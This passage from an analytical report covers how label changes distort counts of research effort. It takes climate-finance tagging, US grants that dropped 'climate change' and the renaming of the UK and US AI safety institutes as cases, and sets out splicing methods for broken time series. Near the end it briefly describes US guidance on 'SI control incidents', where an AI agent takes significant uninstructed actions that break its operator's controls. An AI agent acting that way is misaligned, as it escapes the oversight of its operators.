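The last two rows are the most useful for anyone planning a similar count. They cover the same projects, but the result falls by more than half when the standard is the judgement of people who had read the documents. Short descriptions probably inflate the other figures in the table as well.

They also distort comparisons between donors. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, a report by a group that analyses aid data, found that the classifier trained on 1,500 projects confirmed about 90% of Canada's "principal" projects but only 19% of Japan's. Japan may well mark too generously, but its project descriptions also leave little room to mention the climate. Borst and colleagues found that they were typically 78 characters long, compared with 315 for the other large donors.

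Rereading project descriptions misses cases where only part of a project fits the label but too much of its budget is counted. CARE cites a World Bank project to rebuild houses in Nepal after an earthquake, where 86% of the budget was counted as climate finance. Earthquakes are not a climate risk, though some of the work may have helped people cope with a changing climate.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

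A constant share of wrongly marked projects would not distort the measured growth of climate aid, but the share that Borst and colleagues' classifier marked down fell from 77% in 2010 to 67% in 2019. Donors may have become more careful, or the fall may reflect longer project descriptions. The typical description grew by about half over those years, and the classifier's scores matched the donors' more often when descriptions were longer. The correction cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it applies the same factor to every year.

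Relevant projects that donors failed to mark in the early years distorted the trend more. The amount of aid that donors had not screened for climate aims fell from $37.4 billion in 2009 to $4 billion in 2021. One of the unscreened projects was for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda". Development Initiatives calculated that climate aid from national governments rose almost fivefold, from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022. When it assumed that unscreened aid had contained the same mix of projects as the rest, the totals became $8.9 billion and $24.1 billion, a rise of 2.7 times. This correction may be too large, since officials were perhaps more likely to skip projects with no obvious link to the climate.

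In *Missing baselines* (2024), Euan Ritchie, an adviser at Development Initiatives, applied a more precise method to British aid. Ritchie trained a language model on 4,000 project descriptions from 2022, half of which the Foreign Office had tagged as climate finance, and used it to find projects similar to the tagged ones in earlier years. The Foreign Office had tagged 85% of the money that the model identified in 2022, but only about 51% in 2011 to 2014. Its official climate finance grew by 34% between 2016 and 2022, but the increase falls to 7% when the untagged projects are included.

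Ritchie's model copies the ministry's 2022 tagging habits, including any mistakes, which is acceptable for measuring a trend. More seriously, a model trained on 2022 projects will tend to match the ministry's tags best in 2022, even if officials never changed their habits, because the wording of descriptions changes over time. Ritchie also added projects the ministry had missed without removing any it had wrongly tagged, and the records for earlier years are incomplete. The 7% is therefore a rough figure, though these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

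Almost all renewable energy projects cut emissions, so the share that donors mark as climate-related depends mostly on how careful the donors are. They marked 58% of this aid in 2009 and 91% in 2022. The simplest correction, and perhaps the most convincing, is to apply the 2022 shares to every year. When Ritchie did this, growth fell from 268% to 127%.

### American grants that stopped mentioning climate change

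The National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes a title and summary for each research grant it makes. In November 2017, ten months into Donald Trump's first term, NPR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* reported a sharp drop in the number of grants whose title or summary mentioned "climate change". Scientific American's *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves* put the drop at 40% from 2016. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, objected that the phrase had already become much less common under President Obama. NPR had reported a steady decline too, so the change of president can explain only part of the fall.

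There is good evidence that some scientists reworded their grants. Four told NPR that they had removed the phrase "climate change" from proposals or summaries, or had advised students who did. Others said that NSF staff, after approving a project, encouraged them to leave the phrase out of the public summary. But none of the scientists NPR spoke to had seen politicians interfere in who received grants.

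NPR searched for the missing grants using substitute terms such as "extreme weather" and "environmental change", and found only a slight increase in their use. Either less of the research was being funded, or scientists were describing it in words NPR hadn't searched for. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms, later told the environmental news outlet Grist that everything he had called "climate" became "coastal resilience" in those years.

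The fall in Trump's second term was much larger. Grist counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a drop of 83%, although Grist reports it as 77%. In March 2025, managers at the Department of Agriculture's research service also told staff to avoid more than 100 words and phrases in agreements and contracts, about a third of them related to climate change. Staff switched to terms such as "elevated temperatures" and "soil health", which ordinary farming research also uses.

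Research itself clearly shrank this time, unlike in 2017. The NSF made 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year and terminated thousands of existing ones, according to Eos, a magazine about earth and space science. If new grants on climate change had also fallen by 20%, about 711 of the 889 would have remained. Rewording and the rejection of climate proposals in particular would have to explain the other 563 missing grants. Grist thinks both played a part, but neither its count nor NPR's can show how much each contributed, because that would require reading the grants that don't use the phrase.

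Counts that don't depend on wording also point to a real cut. UA.News' *NOAA issued 74% fewer grants in the US* (2026) reported that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which funds many local climate adaptation projects, had awarded 229 grants of all kinds by 2 September 2026, against an average of 891 by that date. Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base* (2026) reported that the NSF was heading for its fewest new grants in four decades. An analyst who attributed the whole fall in mentions of "climate change" to cautious wording would miss these losses.

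Labels can also affect which work survives. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist that officials had cut funding for a project on growing plants without soil because it carried a climate label. The scientist said the project had little to do with climate change and had received the label only to satisfy the Biden administration. A count of climate projects would have been too high while the project ran, then recorded its end as a loss of climate research.

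### Comparing a grant with itself

A study of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, came closer to separating changes in wording from changes in the work. The researchers searched 17,701 grant summaries for politically sensitive words, including "climate change", "gender" and "disability". BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports that these words became 25% less common between January 2024 and June 2025. Most of the words are unrelated to climate, so the figure isn't comparable with the NSF's.

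The steepest fall, 51%, came between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. Some applicants may have acted early, but October was probably also an unusually high month, since the fall over the whole period was only half as large.

The researchers also compared 1,967 grants in 2024 with the same grants in 2025, and again found fewer of the listed words. This is much better evidence of relabelling than a fall in the total, because rejected proposals and cancelled projects can't affect it. Some scientists may still have changed their research along with their summaries. The scientists also may not have chosen the new words themselves. *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, reports that NIH staff now review existing grants as well as new applications and enforce changes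 to those that don't match the agency's priorities.

### Why the AI counts may behave differently

Britain promised £11.6 billion of climate finance between 2021/22 and 2025/26. To help reach that sum, officials searched existing projects for climate spending they had missed and found about £215 million, Ritchie reports. Neither of the renamed AI institutes had to prove that it spent a given amount on "safety", so their staff did not have this reason to stretch the word.

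Donors marked too many projects as climate aid even before they promised $100 billion in 2009. In Michaelowa and Michaelowa's data, which end in 2008, nearly a third of the marked projects were clearly irrelevant to climate change. A popular label and a loose definition seem to have been enough to cause this, and "AI safety" had both in 2023.

The climate totals also changed through thousands of separate decisions, so researchers could estimate the error from a sample. By contrast, when a government renames an institute, its whole budget leaves the count of work labelled "AI safety" at once. Sampling can't help with two institutes, but it isn't needed because anyone can look up their current names.

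American scientists dropped "climate change" from their grants because they feared losing money, which makes their position more like that of individual AI researchers than that of the institutes. British ministers took "safety" out of their institute's name but kept funding it, so its staff had no need to disguise their work. The scientists whom NIST told to remove "AI safety" from their listed skills had more reason to be careful. How far they changed their wording is unknown, and the 83% fall at the NSF can't be used to estimate it because it combines reworded grants with research that never received funding.

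## Joining the years into one series

A yearly count of catastrophic-risk work that starts in 2024 spans three institute name changes, two in 2025 and one in 2026. Official statisticians know this problem well because they often change their definitions. According to the OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007), a series is continuous only if every figure uses the same definitions and methods. A sudden change can come from the measurement, such as a new classification, or from a real event, such as a war or a new tax.

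Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 and removed bias from its remit. The new name changed which searches find the institute, and the new remit changed its work, at least on paper. An analyst should correct the figures for the new name but keep any real change in the work.

### Following a body through its names

The analyst first finds a feature of each body that stays the same when its name changes. For the UK institute, the best one is its line in the science ministry's budget. The US institute has no law of its own yet, though the House bill would give it one, so the analyst can instead use its $10 million a year or its web address. In November 2026 NIST still kept the institute's page at an address ending in "aisi", the initials of its first name. NIST also uses a single web tag for the institute's work under its first two names.

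Research agreements are useful too. The data company Scale AI announced a partnership with the institute in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The first result came out on 28 October 2026, when the institute had its third name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions, chosen because the answers could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Counting by name would put the agreement and its result under different bodies.

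Following two or three of these identifiers is safer than relying on one, since any of them can change. The AI Safety Institute numbered its 2024 draft guide on misuse NIST 800-1 (SIIA, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1*, 2024). CAISI continued the numbering with AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). But the institute's November 2026 draft is numbered SP 2400-801, perhaps because the old prefix contained "AI". An analyst who followed only the old numbers could have tracked the institute through its first renaming but would have lost it after the second.

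Websites can also change. The Pentagon's AI office got a new name and a redesigned site. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts wanted the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor had supplied. Analysts should therefore save dated copies of the pages they rely on.

### A dated table of names

The next step is to record every name change, with its date and any change in the work. New federal pages may not help much. Trump's order states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms wherever it applies, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

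| Date | Old name | New name | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce (UK) | Frontier AI Taskforce | None known |
| 2 November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | AI Safety Institute | Some duties, such as finding public-service uses for AI, stayed in the ministry |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Bias and freedom of speech out, criminal misuse in |
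| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Discrimination and privacy out, foreign AI and foreign regulation in |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | None announced |
| Early December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Same ten members |
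| 29 September to 12 October 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Almost none |
| 13 November 2026 | The Pentagon's AI office | Super Intelligence Office | Existing programmes continued |

The exact day of the US institute's latest name change is unclear, so the table gives a range. It runs from the order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) to an early press report that used the new name. Related bodies need separate rows. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, was called the NIST SI Consortium by October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

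### Counting the same year twice

The analyst then counts at least one year under both the old rule and the new one. Statistical offices spend considerable money on such overlaps. When Italy's statistics office, Istat, replaced its labour survey, it ran the old and new surveys together for five quarters, from early 2003 to early 2004, on different samples of households, as Discenza explains. Definitions changed again in 2021, and Istat's *Italian Time Series Back Recalculation* describes an overlap as essential for adjusting the earlier figures. An analyst of AI papers or grants can produce an overlap much more cheaply by applying both rules to the same records.

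It helps to apply both the old and new rules to one year before the renaming and one year after it. A search for "AI safety" in institutes' names would have found both the British and American institutes in 2024, but would find neither in 2026. An analyst who compared the rules only in 2026 might conclude that the old rule had always missed these institutes.

Where the records allow, the analyst should also count earlier years again under the new rule. In *Long Time Series Issues in the EU National Accounts*, a paper for the EU's statistics office, Kuhnert (2006) considers recompiling the figures from the original data the most reliable method. Recompiling a few years and estimating those in between takes less work. The simplest method, which Kuhnert calls "quick-and-dirty", is to start from the new figures and work backwards using the old growth rates.

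The OECD advises going back two or three years if possible. For someone working in 2026, three years covers the whole history of both institutes. Papers are fairly easy to recount because a classifier can process old abstracts as well as new ones, but staff are harder to recount because neither institute has published a yearly record of who worked on what.

The analyst should publish both series and mark the break. The OECD suggests marking a break with a line across the table, a footnote or a separate new series, and advises against joining the points on a graph across it. A note should give the date, the reason and the size of the change. It could say, for example, "Figures before 2025 count work presented as AI safety. Figures from 2025 on count work on weapons, severe cyberattacks and loss of control, whatever it is called. For 2025, the old rule gives 600 and the new rule 900."

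### Splicing years that nobody can recount

Suppose those invented figures are right, but the records for 2023 and 2024 are too poor to recount. The analyst can splice the two series by multiplying the earlier figures by 900/600, or 1.5. If the old rule gave 400 in 2023 and 500 in 2024, the spliced figures are 600 and 750. The Dutch central bank, DNB, uses this method for some breaks in its statistics.

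Splicing can correct the level of the earlier figures, but it preserves their growth rate, including any error in it. For example, if splicing changes a rise from 400 to 600 between 2023 and 2025 into a rise from 600 to 900, the count still grows by 50%.

If the new rule is accurate, the factor of 1.5 equals the old rule's 2025 precision divided by its 2025 recall. Using this factor for 2023 assumes that the ratio was the same in both years. The next table shows what happens if it wasn't, assuming for simplicity that everything the old rule found was relevant.

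| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 400 | 500 | 600 | +50% |
| Spliced series | 600 | 750 | 900 | +50% |
| True effort if people were adopting the label (recall 40%, 50%, 67%) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| True effort if people were dropping the label (recall 80%, 75%, 67%) | 500 | 667 | 900 | +80% |

The spliced series could reflect either a 10% fall or an 80% rise. The label "AI safety" probably gained users in 2023 and 2024, and governments began to drop it in 2025, so a single factor is unlikely to work for all three years.

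A splice can preserve the error it was meant to remove, as the 2025 headcount of the AI safety field shows. Leaving out the two renamed institutes cut McAleese's total from 1,104 FTE to 1,019, a ratio of 1.083. Multiplying the 2024 estimate of 787 by that ratio gives 853. But the 787 already included both institutes. The spliced series, from 853 to 1,104, therefore shows the same misleading 29% growth as the series from 787 to 1,019. Counting the institutes in both years, from 787 to 1,104, gives 40%.

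Guidance for national greenhouse gas inventories includes a useful check. Witi, Romano and colleagues (2019), in *Time Series Consistency*, prefer several overlap years, because a single year may be unusual and can't reveal a trend. They calculate the adjusted figure as follows:

y₀ = x₀ × (1/N) × Σ(yᵢ/xᵢ)

Here x₀ is the old figure for the early year and y₀ is the adjusted figure. For each of the N overlap years, xᵢ is the result from the old method and yᵢ is the result from the new one. The formula multiplies x₀ by the average ratio of yᵢ to xᵢ.

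Witi and colleagues give the example of an invented country that changes how it estimates methane from charcoal production. Over seven years of overlap, the ratio of new to old estimates stays between 0.90 and 0.96, with an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.028. That is steady enough to splice the series by multiplying the old estimates by 0.93, so 4,000 for 2001 becomes 3,720. Witi and colleagues advise against splicing when the two methods show different trends. In the example where people were adopting the label, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2 and then 1.5, so the analyst would have had a warning. The OECD points out that even a steady ratio may not hold for years before the overlap.

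Another method suits an old series that missed new, fast-growing activities. *A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series* describes how to divide the correction between the level of the old series and its growth. This may fit AI research better than a constant factor, because some of its subjects, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, are new. In a crude version, the analyst could use a factor of 1 for 2023, 1.25 for 2024 and 1.5 for 2025. The series would then be 400, 625 and 900, with growth of 125% instead of the 50% that a constant factor gives. Publishing both versions would let readers see how much the growth depends on the choice of factor.

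If the versions differ this much, it may be better to leave the earlier years unadjusted. Kuhnert argues that some breaks "are simply that: breaks", and that misleading past figures can do more harm than none.

### The two institutes from 2024 to 2026

The table below combines the figures for the British and American institutes. The money figures cover each country's own budget year, so they don't match the calendar years exactly.

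| Institute and year | Name | Money | Evaluations | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | AI Safety Institute | No published sum | No yearly total | 23 posts, about 8 directly on catastrophic risk |
| UK, 2025 | AI Security Institute from 14 February | £66m | Over 30 models since November 2023 | 33 posts, about 14 directly on catastrophic risk |
| UK, 2026 | AI Security Institute | £60m, plus any share of the extra £120m | Still "over 30" in July | 41 posts by 26 October, about 21 directly on catastrophic risk |
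| US, 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | $10m | No yearly total | Two joint model reports with the UK, draft guide on misuse |
| US, 2025 | CAISI from 3 June | $10m | No yearly total | Reports on DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| US, 2026 | CAISI, then CAISSI by 12 October | $10m | Over 40 in total by May | Reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, guidance on testing and incidents |

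The conclusion depends on which column is used. By name, there were two AI safety institutes at the end of 2024 and none a year later. The combined budget fell by about 8% between 2025 and 2026, converting at $1.33 to the pound and excluding the extra British money. The evaluation totals show no trend, and British publications increased.

American publications are harder to judge. All three model reports from 2026 came out before the end of July, and publication then halted. A monthly count would show the halt, but the yearly count in the table goes from two to two to three, which looks like slight growth.

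The institute did keep publishing guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. The definition excludes agents that misbehave because an attacker has tricked them. The guidance is work on loss of control, although the institute's official task list doesn't mention that danger.

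In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, NIST asked for comments on another guide. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know, and evaluators often measure it to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A rule based on function would include the October guidance and probably the November draft, but a title search for "AI safety" would find neither.

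### Signs of a false trend

A sudden change in the figures in the month of a renaming is suspicious, because hiring, layoffs and research projects usually take longer. The analyst can plot the figures by month and compare the dates of any sudden changes with those in the name table. If spending and staff did not change at the same time, the renaming is the most likely cause.

A "closure" and a "founding" in the same month are another sign that an institute may only have been renamed. The entry *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST)* in the online directory Failure First gives 2025 as the year CAISI was established, although it describes the centre as a renamed successor. Someone who combined this entry with an older list could record one institute closing and another opening in June 2025. The same could happen with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, a partner in the October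 guidance. This is almost certainly the agency's 2023 AI Security Center under a new name.

A total that changes while budgets stay the same also needs checking. The US institute, for example, disappeared from searches for "AI safety" although its budget hadn't changed. But a steady budget doesn't prove that the work was steady, since the institute later stopped publishing model reports with no known budget cut.

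"CAISI" can refer to a Canadian or an American body. Canada launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024, about seven months before the American institute took the same initials. A search for "CAISI" may therefore return work from before the American CAISI existed, or lead a reader to attribute Canadian funding for the Alignment Project to the United States. It will also miss "CAISSI", which has an extra S. Adding "NIST" or "Canada" to the search should remove most of the confusion.

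A new label sometimes appears on work that predates it. In May 2026, more than four months before Trump's order, over 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which published the findings in November, describes the event as a workshop on "SI" incidents. Counting by event date would therefore show federal work on "SI" before the government had adopted the term. Recording each document's original title and the dates of both the event and the publication prevents this mistake.

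### If "AI safety" comes back into fashion

If officials return to the phrase "AI safety", a count that starts in 2025 or 2026 will exaggerate growth. In the invented three-year example of the counting rules, the labelled count in the last year was 900 and true effort was 1,500. Suppose effort stays at 1,500 the next year, but recall returns to 0.90 and precision to 0.60, as when the label was in fashion. The count would then rise by 150%, to 2,250.

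The best way to prepare for the label's return is to measure the low point now. An analyst can run the old search for 2026, save the results, and estimate the search's precision and recall by reading samples of what it found and missed. Repeating this every year would show when people start using the label again. The analyst should also settle the function rule before that happens and show growth from 2023 and 2024 as well as from the later years.

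The name table should treat a returning label as another renaming. If Congress passed the House bill and restored "safety" to the American institute's name, a new search might show an agency founded in 2027 with $20 million. The institute already receives $10 million, so the real increase would be $10 million if Congress also appropriated the full $20 million.
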